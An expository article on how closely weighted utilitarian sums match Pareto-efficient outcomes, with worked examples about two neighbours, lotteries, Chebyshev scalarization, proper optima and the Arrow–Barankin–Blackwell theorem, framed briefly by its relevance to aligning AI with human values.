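# Weighted utilitarian sums and Pareto efficiency: how closely they match and what this means for aligning AI with human values

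## Utilities, efficient outcomes and weighted sums

Pareto efficiency and the weighted utilitarian sum are two standards for judging outcomes that affect more than one person. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A weighted utilitarian sum multiplies a number for each person's satisfaction by that person's weight and adds up the results, and the best outcome has the highest total. The weights set the rate at which one person's gain makes up for another's loss, a comparison that Pareto efficiency doesn't require. Under fairly mild conditions, almost the same outcomes meet both standards. Economists have studied this match since the mid-twentieth century. It is also relevant to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, because an AI could in principle aim at any efficient outcome of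 people's extrapolated goals (what they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer) without anyone choosing the weights.

### What a utility number means

A person's utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. To give meaning to the gaps between the numbers, economists look at choices between lotteries, which are gambles that yield outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, then there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The axioms are that the person can compare any two lotteries, that the preferences never run in a circle, that for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture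 of those two is exactly as good, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change the preference between them. Suppose Ada's favourite outcome has utility 10 and her least favourite has utility 1. If she is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 7/9 chance of her favourite and a 2/9 chance of her least favourite, then the third outcome has utility 7/9 × 10 + 2/9 × 1 = 8. The 10 and the 1 are arbitrary, and any other pair would work as long as the better outcome had the higher number. Preferences therefore determine a utility function except for its zero point and its unit. Adding a constant to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive constant, gives a new function that describes the same choices. Boadway and Bruce (1984), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, compare this to temperature, where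 Fahrenheit and Celsius readings carry the same information on different scales.

Ada's 8 thus reflects which gambles she would take. It does not measure how strongly she feels, and we cannot tell from her gambles whether her 8 is more or less than another person's 6.

### Two people and four outcomes

Ada and her neighbour Ben share a plot of land and have four plans for it. They could build the workshop Ada wants, plant the garden Ben wants, split the plot, or plant the garden and put a wall around it, which would spoil Ada's view and do nothing for Ben.

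| Plan | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Total, weights 1 and 1 | Total, weights 3 and 1 | Total, weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 16 |
| Split | 8 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| Garden | 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Walled garden | 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 28 |

Each plan has a *utility vector*, a list with one number per person for how well the outcome satisfies that person's preferences. The workshop's utility vector is (10, 2). The *feasible set*, which economists call the utility possibility set, contains every achievable utility vector, and here it has four members.

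A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Taking down the wall is one, since Ada goes from 1 to 3 and Ben stays at 9. In symbols, a move from $u$ to $v$ is a Pareto improvement if $v_i \ge u_i$ for every person $i$ and $v_j > u_j$ for at least one person $j$. A *Pareto optimum*, or efficient outcome, is a feasible outcome with no feasible Pareto improvement. The workshop, the split and the garden all qualify, because any move among them makes one of the neighbours worse off. Together they make up the *frontier*, the set of all Pareto optima.

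The workshop is efficient and the walled garden is not, but this doesn't make the workshop better by Pareto's standard. Moving from the walled garden to the workshop would lower Ben's utility by 7 units, so the move is not a Pareto improvement, and the criterion does not rank the two plans.

The walled garden is still a *weak Pareto optimum*, a feasible outcome from which it is impossible to make everyone strictly better off at once. Ben already has 9, the most that any plan gives him, so no change can make both neighbours better off. Every Pareto optimum is also a weak one, but the walled garden shows that the reverse is false. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, judge the weak notion less satisfactory as an ethical standard. This seems right, since it allows an outcome that includes a pointless wall. Theorists keep the weak notion mainly because it fits well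 with sums in which some people's weights are zero.

*Welfare weights* are nonnegative numbers, not all zero, that multiply each person's utility before the addition. For $n$ people with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the total is

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n,$$

and a *welfare optimum* is a feasible outcome that maximises this total for some welfare weights. With equal weights the split has the highest total, 14. If Ada's weight is three times Ben's, the workshop comes out ahead by 32 to 30, and if Ben's is three times Ada's, the garden does, with 30. Only the ratio of the weights matters. The workshop has the highest total whenever Ada's weight is more than twice Ben's, the garden has it whenever her weight is above zero but below three fifths of his, and the split has it in between.

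The walled garden never has the highest weighted sum when both weights are positive, because the open garden gives Ada 2 more and Ben the same. But if Ada's weight is zero, the two gardens tie at 9, and the walled garden counts as a welfare optimum even though it is Pareto inefficient.

We can choose the unit of each person's utility freely, but with fixed weights that choice can change which plan has the highest total. If we multiply all of Ada's utilities by 10, they become 100, 80, 30 and 10. She would make the same choices as before, and the same three plans are efficient. But with equal weights the workshop now has the highest total, 102 against 86 for the split, and restoring the old totals requires cutting Ada's weight to a tenth. Changing her zero point doesn't affect which plan has the highest total, since it shifts every total by the same amount. So "equal weights" has no definite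 meaning until someone decides how Ada's unit compares with Ben's.

### Where the two criteria come from

The sum is the older idea. *Welfare economics* (Baujard, 2013), a history of the field, traces it to utilitarianism, which since Jeremy Bentham had aimed to measure and improve both individual and collective well-being. The Cambridge school of Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou turned the idea into an economic formula. The American economist Abram Bergson later described that school as treating a community's welfare as a plain sum of individual satisfactions (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005, *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*).

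Vilfredo Pareto published his criterion in an article of 1894 and again in his *Manuale d'economia politica* of 1906, according to Loterre's *Pareto efficiency*. He wrote of "ophelimity" where later economists write of utility. Baujard writes that he wanted economists to treat it as a mere ranking and to stop comparing it between people. Under his 1906 definition, a group enjoys maximum ophelimity in a position if any slight move away from it must please some members and displease others. The modern definition covers large moves as well. Economists first spoke mostly of Pareto optimality, which means the same as Pareto efficiency. In *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency*, Berthonnet and Delclite (2015) found in a database of 10,000 publications that "efficiency" has gradually taken over since the 1970s, which they read as a move away from openly ethical analysis.

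An argument by Lionel Robbins turned many economists from the sum to Pareto's criterion. In a 1932 book, he disputed that comparisons of satisfaction between people have any scientific meaning. He argued that neither introspection nor observation can show how intense one person's satisfaction is relative to another's, so anyone who compares them is making a value judgment. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. The readings must be weighted before they can be combined, and Hicks saw no relevant reason to prefer any particular weights. He considered equal weights "just one possible system of weights like the rest." The rescaling of Ada's utilities supports his point, at least as long as nobody supplies a common unit.

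Hicks built on Pareto instead. He defined an optimum organisation of the economy as one in which each individual is as well off as possible, when the only reorganisations permitted are those that leave no one worse off. He granted that this definition allows an indefinite number of optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth.

This is a serious limitation. In Baujard's example, one rich person owns everything in a society. Moving to equal shares would hurt that person, so the Pareto criterion cannot rank equal shares above the status quo, however repellent the status quo may be. Most public policies also hurt some group to benefit another, as Marc Fleurbaey points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks tried to extend the criterion with compensation tests. Kaldor's version counts a change as an improvement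 if the gainers could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Fleurbaey's objections look decisive against using such a test in place of weights. It can rank each of two situations above the other. It is also unnecessary when the gainers do compensate the losers, since the change then already counts as an improvement under the Pareto criterion, and when they don't, the mere possibility of compensation does nothing for the losers.

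Pareto more or less understood the difficulty himself. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Pareto Optimum*, he argued in a 1913 article that anyone giving policy advice must turn from economics to sociology to choose among the optima.

### Why economists wanted to connect them

In 1938 Bergson proposed what became known as the social welfare function, and Paul Samuelson developed it in his *Foundations* of 1947. It assigns a number to every social state, usually in the form $W(U_1, \dots, U_n)$, where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $W$ rises whenever anyone's utility rises. The weighted sum is one of the simplest examples. Boadway and Bruce list it next to the product of everyone's utilities and the utility of the worst-off person, though this last measure need not rise when someone better off gains.

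Bergson's construction gave economists a first reason to connect the two criteria. He maximised such a function within the limits of technology and resources and derived the conditions that an optimum must meet. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Welfare Economics*, most of these conditions were shared by schools of thought that disagreed mainly about the ideal distribution of welfare. Someone who favours Ada and someone who favours Ben can both object to the wall. Economists could therefore work on efficiency and leave disagreements about distribution to the choice of $W$.

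Samuelson acknowledged how much that left to $W$. In passages collected by Fleurbaey and Mongin, he describes infinitely many efficient positions, ranging from one where a single individual has all the advantage, through compromises, to one where another individual does. He holds that nobody can decide which is best without a well-defined $W$, and that "any possible opinion is admissible" in choosing $W$. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, he adds that whoever changes the utility numbers should change the form of $W$ to match, so that every social decision stays the same. Cutting Ada's weight to a tenth is an example of this adjustment. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the Bergson–Samuelson function against its later critics, but they concede that it was useless for making policy decisions because nobody had specified its shape.

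A second reason is practical. Confirming directly that an outcome is efficient requires checking it against every feasible alternative, whereas maximising a weighted sum is a standard optimisation problem with many established methods. Che and colleagues want an exact link so that they can use those methods to trace how the whole set of Pareto optima shifts when circumstances change.

Che and colleagues also mention that some philosophical writers appeal to Pareto optimality to justify utilitarianism, which is otherwise open to Robbins's complaint about comparing people. If the efficient outcomes were exactly the welfare optima, anyone who insisted on efficiency would always choose an outcome that maximizes some weighted sum, whether or not they believed in adding utilities. They note that an approximate match supports this argument less well than an exact one. Even an exact match would give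 it only limited support, since weights that fit an outcome after the fact need not be anyone's reason for choosing it. For example, Ada and Ben may split the plot because they are tired of arguing, and there will still be weights under which the split is best.

Weighted sums and efficiency match closely if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as it does when people can draw lots among all the outcomes. Every efficient outcome then maximises some weighted sum, and every outcome that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is efficient. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell published in 1953 closes most of the gap between those two statements.

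For Ada and Ben, efficiency rules out the wall. It also rules out tossing a coin between the workshop and the garden, because that gives them expected utilities of 6.5 and 5.5, while the split gives them 8 and 6. The workshop, the split and the garden remain, with Ada's utility ranging from 10 down to 3 and Ben's from 2 up to 9. If every efficient outcome is the best one under some weights, how much does efficiency alone narrow the choice?

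## Why weighted sums give efficient outcomes, and when the converse holds

When the feasible set is convex, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities, and nearly every outcome that maximizes such a sum is efficient. Two theorems establish this, one for each direction. Their proofs are short and show where the match can fail.

### Positive weights are enough

Suppose that $u$ has the highest weighted sum in the feasible set, that every weight is positive, and that some feasible $v$ is nevertheless a Pareto improvement on $u$. Then $v_i \ge u_i$ for every person $i$, and $v_k > u_k$ for at least one person $k$. The difference between the two totals is

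$$\sum_i w_i v_i - \sum_i w_i u_i = \sum_i w_i (v_i - u_i) \ge w_k (v_k - u_k) > 0.$$

So $v$ has a higher total than $u$, which contradicts the assumption that $u$ has the highest total. Therefore no feasible Pareto improvement on $u$ exists, so $u$ is a Pareto optimum.

The proof works for any feasible set, whether it contains a few separate plans, like the neighbours' four, or a continuous range. Grasmair (2024) gives it in this general form in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*. The result also doesn't depend on adding utilities. If a function rises whenever someone's utility rises and nobody's falls, every outcome that maximises it is efficient. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) uses this fact to turn problems with several goals into problems with one. The efficiency of the outcomes that weighted sums select is therefore no reason to prefer sums to other such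 functions.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a maximum exists. If both neighbours' utilities could grow without limit, no plan would have the highest total. A feasible set that is closed and bounded contains an outcome with the highest total, and therefore at least one Pareto optimum.

### What a zero weight does

The last inequality in the proof holds only if $w_k$ is positive. If the only person who gains has a weight of zero, the total stays the same. Che and colleagues illustrate this with a two-person example in which the right-hand edge of the convex feasible set is a vertical segment. Person 1's utility is at its maximum everywhere on the segment, and person 2's utility rises from bottom to top. Under the weights (1, 0), every point on the segment maximises the sum, but only the top point is efficient.

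When Ada's weight is zero, the walled garden is a welfare optimum for the same reason. In Grasmair's more extreme case, one person has all the weight and the same utility in every outcome, so every feasible outcome maximises the sum.

Maximising a weighted sum still guarantees a weak Pareto optimum when some weights are zero. At least one person has a positive weight, so a change that made everyone strictly better off would raise the total. If only one utility vector has the highest total, that vector is a full Pareto optimum, because any Pareto improvement on it would have a total at least as high.

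Requiring every weight to be positive would rule out the walled garden, but it would also rule out some efficient outcomes. In Che and colleagues' figure, the frontier curves smoothly into the vertical segment, and the point where they meet is efficient but does not maximise any weighted sum in which both weights are positive. The theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell deals with such points.

### From an efficient outcome back to weights

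For the converse, let $U$ be a convex feasible set and $u^*$ a Pareto optimum in it. We want welfare weights under which $u^*$ has the highest weighted sum in $U$.

Start with the region that is strictly better than $u^*$ for everyone. Call it $B$:

$$B = \{v : v_i > u^*_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

It includes all such utility vectors, feasible or not. If $u^*$ is the split, at (8, 6), then $B$ is the quadrant above and to the right of that point, without its edges. No feasible vector lies in $B$, because any such vector would be a Pareto improvement on $u^*$. $B$ is also convex, since any point on the line segment between two vectors that give everyone more than $u^*$ also gives everyone more than $u^*$.

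A standard result, the separating hyperplane theorem, guarantees that a flat boundary fits between two convex sets with no point in common. With two people the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. In symbols, there are numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

$$\sum_i w_i u_i \le c \le \sum_i w_i v_i \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U \text{ and every } v \text{ in } B.$$

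Next we show that the boundary passes through $u^*$. Since $u^*$ is feasible, its total is at most $c$. Adding any positive amount to everyone's utility at $u^*$ gives a vector in $B$, so $B$ contains vectors as close to $u^*$ as we like. Every vector in $B$ has a total of at least $c$, so the total of $u^*$ is also at least $c$. It therefore equals $c$, and no feasible outcome has a higher total.

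We still have to show that no $w_i$ is negative. The region $B$ contains vectors in which Ada is slightly better off than at $u^*$ and Ben is better off by any amount, however large. If Ben's $w_i$ were negative, a large enough gain for him would push the total below $c$, which is impossible because every vector in $B$ has a total of at least $c$. The $w_i$ are therefore nonnegative and not all zero, so they are welfare weights under which $u^*$ is a welfare optimum.

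With two people, the slope of the separating line gives the ratio of their weights. A line through the split has both the workshop and the garden on its lower side exactly when Ada's weight is between three fifths of Ben's and twice his.

The argument allows a weight to be zero, since the line may be vertical or horizontal. Viviano and Bradic (2020) overlook this in *Fair Policy Targeting*, where they look for the fairest policy among all those that are efficient for two social groups. They describe the efficient policies as exactly those that maximise a weighted average with a weight strictly between zero and one. This is too strong in general, because it leaves out efficient points like the top of Che and colleagues' vertical segment.

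Nisan (2013), in *Proof of fungibility theorem*, gives a similar separation proof and points out that it covers only a finite list of utility functions. Although the proof assumes that $u^*$ is efficient, it uses only the fact that no feasible outcome is strictly better for everyone, so it also holds for weak Pareto optima. A dent in the feasible set matters only if it is on the side of the frontier. Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yıldırım (2026), in *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization*, call a problem convexlike if the feasible set becomes convex once we add every vector that is worse than a feasible one. In such problems the welfare optima are exactly the weak Pareto optima. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a common way to meet this condition is to have a convex set of options and convex objectives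 to minimise. For utilities, which we maximise, the equivalent is concave functions, where each further unit of a good adds no more than the one before.

### Outcomes in a dent

The condition can easily fail. Suppose Ada and Ben have only enough water for one vegetable bed. If Ada gets all the water, their utilities are 10 and 0, and if Ben gets it all, they are 0 and 10. If they share it equally, both crops do badly and the utilities are 4 and 4.

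Sharing is efficient, because each of the other plans leaves one neighbour with less than 4. But no weights select it. Its total is $4(w_1 + w_2)$, while the better of the other two plans totals the larger of $10w_1$ and $10w_2$, which is at least their average, $5(w_1 + w_2)$. Sharing is an *unsupported optimum*, a Pareto optimum that maximises no weighted sum because it lies in a dent of the feasible set. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for optimisation problems, uses the same term and warns that the weighted-sum method may miss such points when the options are discrete.

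Weighted sums may miss nearly all efficient outcomes. In an example from Grasmair, someone chooses two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and wants both $x + y$ and $2 - x^2 - y^2$ to be small. Every point on the four edges of the square of options is efficient, yet positive weights select only the four corners. *SURF* (2026) reports a numerical test on two dented frontiers, a parabola and a quarter circle. Evenly spaced weights yielded only the two endpoints of each frontier.

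At an efficient outcome, no small change raises everyone's utility at once. For smooth utilities and unrestricted options, Grasmair uses this fact to derive nonnegative weights at which the effects of any small change cancel out in the weighted sum. If the utilities are concave, that outcome maximizes the sum. If the outcome lies in a dent in the frontier, it can instead have the lowest total on the frontier under those weights.

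An efficient outcome is unsupported exactly when some lottery over the feasible outcomes would give everyone a strictly higher expected utility. Such a lottery has a higher expected total under any welfare weights. That total is an average over the outcomes in the lottery, so at least one of them must also have a higher total than the original outcome. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) contains a theorem of this kind for positive weights. If no such lottery exists, the outcome is a weak Pareto optimum of the larger set that includes all lotteries. That set is convex, so the separation proof supplies the weights. In the dry summer, tossing a fair coin for all the water gives each neighbour an expected utility of 5, which is more than the 4 they get from sharing.

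The test depends on how we measured utility. If we take the square root of every number, the three plans become roughly (3.2, 0), (0, 3.2) and (2, 2), and sharing now has the highest equal-weight total. Both neighbours still rank the three plans as before, so the same plans are efficient. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, study this effect and work out which rescalings preserve both efficiency and support. For von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, though, taking square roots changes the neighbours' preferences over gambles. Ada's original 4 means she is indifferent between half the water and a 40% chance of all of it. After the change, she would need a chance of about 63%. Whether sharing lies in a dent therefore depends on which gambles the neighbours would accept.

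### Lotteries as a repair

If people can draw lots among all the outcomes, the feasible set of expected utilities is convex. A lottery that leads to $u$ with probability $p$ and to $v$ otherwise has expected utilities $pu + (1-p)v$, and as $p$ goes from 0 to 1 these trace the line segment between $u$ and $v$. The LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, to which Nisan's proof is an appendix, gets convexity this way by letting an agent choose at random between whole policies. Machine-learning researchers use randomised policies for the same purpose.

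Allowing lotteries makes sharing the water inefficient, because a coin toss is better for both neighbours, and there are still no weights that select sharing. Whether this is acceptable depends on when we judge. The coin toss is better *ex ante*, meaning by expected utilities before the toss. *Ex post*, meaning by the actual result after the toss, one neighbour has 10 and the other has nothing, and the Pareto criterion doesn't rank that result against sharing.

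When everyone agrees on the probabilities, ex ante efficiency is stricter than ex post efficiency. If a lottery could end in an outcome that allowed a Pareto improvement, we could replace that outcome with the better one and raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. So a lottery that is efficient ex ante leads only to outcomes that are efficient ex post. The reverse is false, since sharing the water is efficient ex post but not ex ante. The same is true of a coin toss between the workshop and the garden, which is worse for both neighbours than the split.

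The best argument for the coin toss is that Ada and Ben both prefer it to sharing, so imposing sharing would overrule them both. Their utilities already include their attitudes to risk, so a general dislike of risk is no reason to reject the toss. If each neighbour feared losing a whole crop enough to refuse the toss, each one's utility for half the water would be above 5, and sharing would no longer lie in a dent.

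But their agreement lasts only until the coin lands, after which the loser would rather share and the winner would not. Nisan's post assumes an agent that can bind itself in advance. A group of people needs an equivalent, such as a contract or an authority that enforces the result. A third party who cares about how people actually end up could also coherently prefer sharing, since the coin is certain to leave one neighbour with nothing. But protecting the eventual loser means refusing something that both neighbours wanted beforehand. Neither view is mistaken, and the choice between them is ethical.

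Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* raised a different objection. One imagined a person who can have either 1,000 units of one resource, food or water, or 100 units of each, and who survives for roughly as many days as the scarcer resource lasts. Maximizing any weighted sum of food and water means choosing 1,000 units of one of them, and the person dies after about a day instead of living for about a hundred. A coin toss between all food and all water gives an expected 500 units of each, which is more than 100 of each, but the person still dies after about a day. Another commenter replied that the example counts the wrong things, because the person wants to survive and food and water are only means to that.

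In the same discussion, someone proposed three options for "my happiness" and "everyone else's happiness", worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2). A coin toss between the first two averages (5, 5), which is better for everyone than the (2, 2) compromise. But suppose neither kind of happiness has value without the other, so that my utility is the smaller of my happiness and ten times everyone else's, and their utility is the smaller of their happiness and ten times mine. Then the first two options, and the toss between them, give everyone a utility of 0, while the compromise gives everyone 2. These cases are good reasons to check that each utility number covers everything the person cares about, but they aren't objections to lotteries when the numbers do.

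Maximising the weighted sum never requires the coin toss. With equal weights, giving Ada all the water, giving it all to Ben and tossing the coin each have an expected total of 10. With any other weights, the neighbour with the larger weight gets the water. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern for any straight frontier, where one ratio of weights selects every point at once. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, but a maximiser of the sum can always pick a winner without one. This is close to the fairness objection that Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi's theorem.

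### Maximising the smallest gain

Someone who favours sharing the water, and who doesn't want to use lotteries, needs a formula other than the weighted sum. One option is to maximise the smallest weighted gain over a reference point. The reference point $z$ lists a starting level of utility for each person, such as what they would have without any agreement. We then choose the outcome with the highest value of

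$$\min_i \; w_i (u_i - z_i),$$

where all the weights are positive. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) gives this formula as the Chebyshev scalarization, one of the two most popular ways to combine several objectives, next to the weighted sum. With equal weights and a reference point of (0, 0), it selects sharing from the three sure plans:

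| Plan | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Total, equal weights | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All water to Ada | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All water to Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared water | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Coin toss (expected utilities) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The formula can reach every efficient outcome $u^*$ that gives each person more than the reference point, whatever the shape of the feasible set. If each person's weight is $1/(u^*_i - z_i)$, everyone's weighted gain at $u^*$ equals 1. An outcome with a higher minimum would give everyone a weighted gain above 1, so everyone would be strictly better off than at $u^*$. No such outcome is feasible, because $u^*$ is efficient. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the corresponding theorem for costs, where the aim is to minimise the largest weighted distance from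 an ideal point. In the *SURF* test, this method found 16 distinct outcomes on each of the frontiers where weighted sums found two.

Multiplying the gains instead of adding them is a smaller departure from the weighted sum. This rule also selects sharing, by 16 to 0. But maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so the rule can still miss efficient outcomes that lie in deep dents in the frontier. If the utilities were (10, 1), (1, 10) and (2, 2), the third outcome would be efficient, but no weighted sum of logarithms would select it. Maximising the smallest gain would select it, with equal weights and a reference point of (0, 0).

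*“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2020), a revised version of Che and colleagues' paper, cites a theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that helps to show what we lose by leaving linear sums. A complete and consistent ranking of utility vectors ranks them by a weighted sum with positive weights exactly when it meets three conditions. It must rank every Pareto improvement higher, small changes in utility must not reverse a strict ranking, and adding the same vector to both alternatives, or multiplying both by the same positive number, must leave their ranking unchanged.

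The smallest-gain formula violates the Pareto condition. In the example of the four plans for the plot, if the reference point is (0, 0) and Ada has ten times Ben's weight, the garden and the walled garden tie at 9, because Ben has the smallest weighted gain in both and the wall makes no difference to him. The formula therefore allows the pointless wall, even though both weights are positive. We can fix this by choosing the tied outcome with the highest ordinary sum, since any Pareto improvement on it would have at least as high a minimum and a higher sum.

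The formula also violates the condition about adding the same vector. With equal weights and a reference point of (0, 0), the split wins with a smallest gain of 6. If we raise Ben's reference level to 5, the smallest gain is 1 for the split and 3 for the garden, so the garden wins. In a weighted sum, each person's zero point doesn't affect the choice, but here somebody has to set it, which is a further value judgment on top of the weights. Setting the reference point can also be difficult in practice. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that learn by trial and error to balance several objectives, had to use a moving estimate because the ideal point its formula required wasn't readily available.

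People whom a decision doesn't affect can still change the formula's result. Suppose a third neighbour has a utility of 1 under all four plans. With equal weights and a reference level of zero for everyone, the smallest gain is then 1 under every plan, so the formula no longer ranks the split above any other plan. In a weighted sum, the third neighbour would add the same amount to each plan's total, so the ranking would stay the same.

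Computation also becomes harder, because the minimum has kinks where the person with the smallest gain changes, and these kinks slow down standard methods. According to Lin and colleagues, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best value takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for a smooth convex problem. They propose a smooth approximation that avoids most of the extra steps.

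Finally, a nonlinear formula makes us choose between ex ante and ex post evaluation, while a weighted sum does not. The expected total of a lottery is the average of the totals of its outcomes, so with a sum it makes no difference whether we add first or average first. With the smallest gain, the order matters. The coin toss scores 5 and beats sharing if we average first, but scores 0 and loses to sharing if we take the minimum in each outcome and then average. Averaging first also causes a problem after the toss. Suppose Ada has won and nobody has used the water yet. Giving it to her now scores 0, while another toss scores 5, so an agent that applies the formula afresh would toss again. It would do the same after every toss, and the crops would get no water.

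## The Arrow–Barankin–Blackwell theorem and the efficient outcomes that positive weights miss

Suppose Ada and Ben can reach any pair of nonnegative utilities whose squares sum to at most 1. The feasible set is then a quarter of a disc, which is convex, and the frontier is the arc from (1, 0), the best outcome for Ada, to (0, 1), the best for Ben. Both ends of the arc are efficient. But if Ada's weight is 1 and Ben's is a positive number $e$, the weighted sum never selects (1, 0), however small $e$ is. It selects

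$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^2}},\ \frac{e}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}\right),$$

which has a total of $\sqrt{1+e^2}$, while (1, 0) has a total of only 1.

| Ben's weight $e$ | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Ben's gain per unit of Ada's loss, compared with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 200 |

As $e$ shrinks, the selected outcomes get arbitrarily close to (1, 0) but never reach it. A weight of exactly zero for Ben does select (1, 0), and no other outcome ties with it here. In general, though, zero weights can also select outcomes like the walled garden. Requiring positive weights prevents this, but the quarter disc shows that it can also exclude an efficient outcome.

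### Trade-off rates without a limit

The last column of the table shows why. Near (1, 0) the arc is almost vertical, so when Ben gains $b$, Ada loses only about $b^2/2$. The ratio of his gain to her loss is about $2/b$, which grows without bound as $b$ shrinks. If Ben's weight is $e$, his gain adds $eb$ to the total, which is more than Ada's loss as long as $b$ is below roughly $2e$. So for every positive $e$, some small move away from (1, 0) raises the total.

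In 1968 Arthur Geoffrion defined a class of efficient outcomes that excludes this case. A *proper Pareto optimum* is a Pareto optimum at which nobody can gain at an arbitrarily small cost to the others, so that trade-off rates are bounded. More exactly, an efficient outcome $u^*$ is proper if there is a number $M$ such that, whenever a feasible $u$ gives some person $i$ more than $u^*$ does, at least one other person $j$ gets less, and

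$$\frac{u_i - u^*_i}{u^*_j - u_j} \le M.$$

The point (1, 0) fails this test for every $M$. If $M$ is large, giving Ben a utility of $1/M$ lowers Ada's utility so little that the ratio of Ben's gain to her loss is almost $2M$.

In a convex feasible set, the proper Pareto optima are exactly the outcomes that maximise some weighted sum in which every weight is positive. Any outcome that maximises such a sum is a proper Pareto optimum even if the set isn't convex. Suppose $u^*$ maximises such a sum for $n$ people, let $r$ be the largest ratio between any two people's weights, and set $M = (n-1)r$. If person $i$ could gain $g$ while nobody else lost as much as $g/M$, the weighted losses of the other $n-1$ people would add up to less than $w_i g$, so the total would rise, which is impossible at a maximum.

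For the other half, suppose $u^*$ is proper with bound $M$, and fix a person $i$. Each feasible outcome gives a list containing $i$'s gain over $u^*$ and, for each other person $j$, $i$'s gain plus $M$ times $j$'s gain, where a loss counts as a negative gain. By the definition, no feasible outcome makes every number in its list positive. These lists form a convex set, so the separation argument that produced welfare weights for efficient outcomes also gives nonnegative weights here, which we can scale to sum to 1, under which the weighted sum of the list is never positive. Person $i$'s gain appears in every entry, so its weight in this sum is exactly 1. If we do this for each person and add the results, everyone's gain has a weight of at least 1 and the sum is still never positive. These are strictly positive weights under which $u^*$ has the highest total.

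Later writers proposed other definitions of properness. *Pareto optimality under nondegeneracy at infinity* (2026) states that Benson's and Henig's definitions agree with Geoffrion's for the optimisation problems it covers, while Borwein's is weaker. The distinction between proper and improper optima also appears in work on group rankings that are only approximately weighted sums. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) gives an example where an approximate Pareto condition isn't enough to make everyone's weight positive, and the example has the same structure as an efficient outcome that isn't proper.

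### The theorem and its proof

Positive weights miss the improper optima, but they can select outcomes arbitrarily close to them. By the *ABB theorem* of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, if the feasible set is convex and compact (closed and bounded), then every Pareto optimum is the limit of a sequence of outcomes that each maximise a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. The weights may change along the sequence, and some may shrink towards zero, as Ben's does in the quarter disc.

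Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell wrote about "admissible points". *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance* (Bitran and Magnanti, 1977) traces the study of these points to mathematical statistics around 1950. Researchers in optimisation now treat the theorem as the first solution to a general "density problem", the question of whether proper optima come arbitrarily close to every efficient one. *On the density of properly maximal claims in financial markets* studies the same problem for traders who face transaction costs.

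The proof is short if we borrow a result from game theory. Let $u^*$ be a Pareto optimum and choose a small positive number $e$. Now imagine two players. One chooses a feasible outcome $u$. The other chooses weights $w$ that sum to 1 and give everyone at least $e$. The payoff is the amount by which the total of $u$ exceeds the total of $u^*$,

$$\sum_i w_i (u_i - u^*_i),$$

and the first player wants it to be high while the second wants it to be low. Both players choose from compact convex sets, and the payoff is linear in each choice. Under these conditions von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point, a pair of choices $u^e$ and $w^e$ that neither player can improve on alone:

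$$\sum_i w^e_i (u_i - u^*_i) \;\le\; \sum_i w^e_i (u^e_i - u^*_i) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i (u^e_i - u^*_i)$$

for every feasible $u$ and every permitted $w$.

By the left-hand inequality, $u^e$ has the highest total under the weights $w^e$. These weights are all positive, so $u^e$ is one of the outcomes that positive weights select. Since $u^*$ is feasible, we can also set $u = u^*$. The left side is then zero, so the middle and right sides are at least zero. Therefore $u^e$ has at least as high a total as $u^*$ under every permitted $w$.

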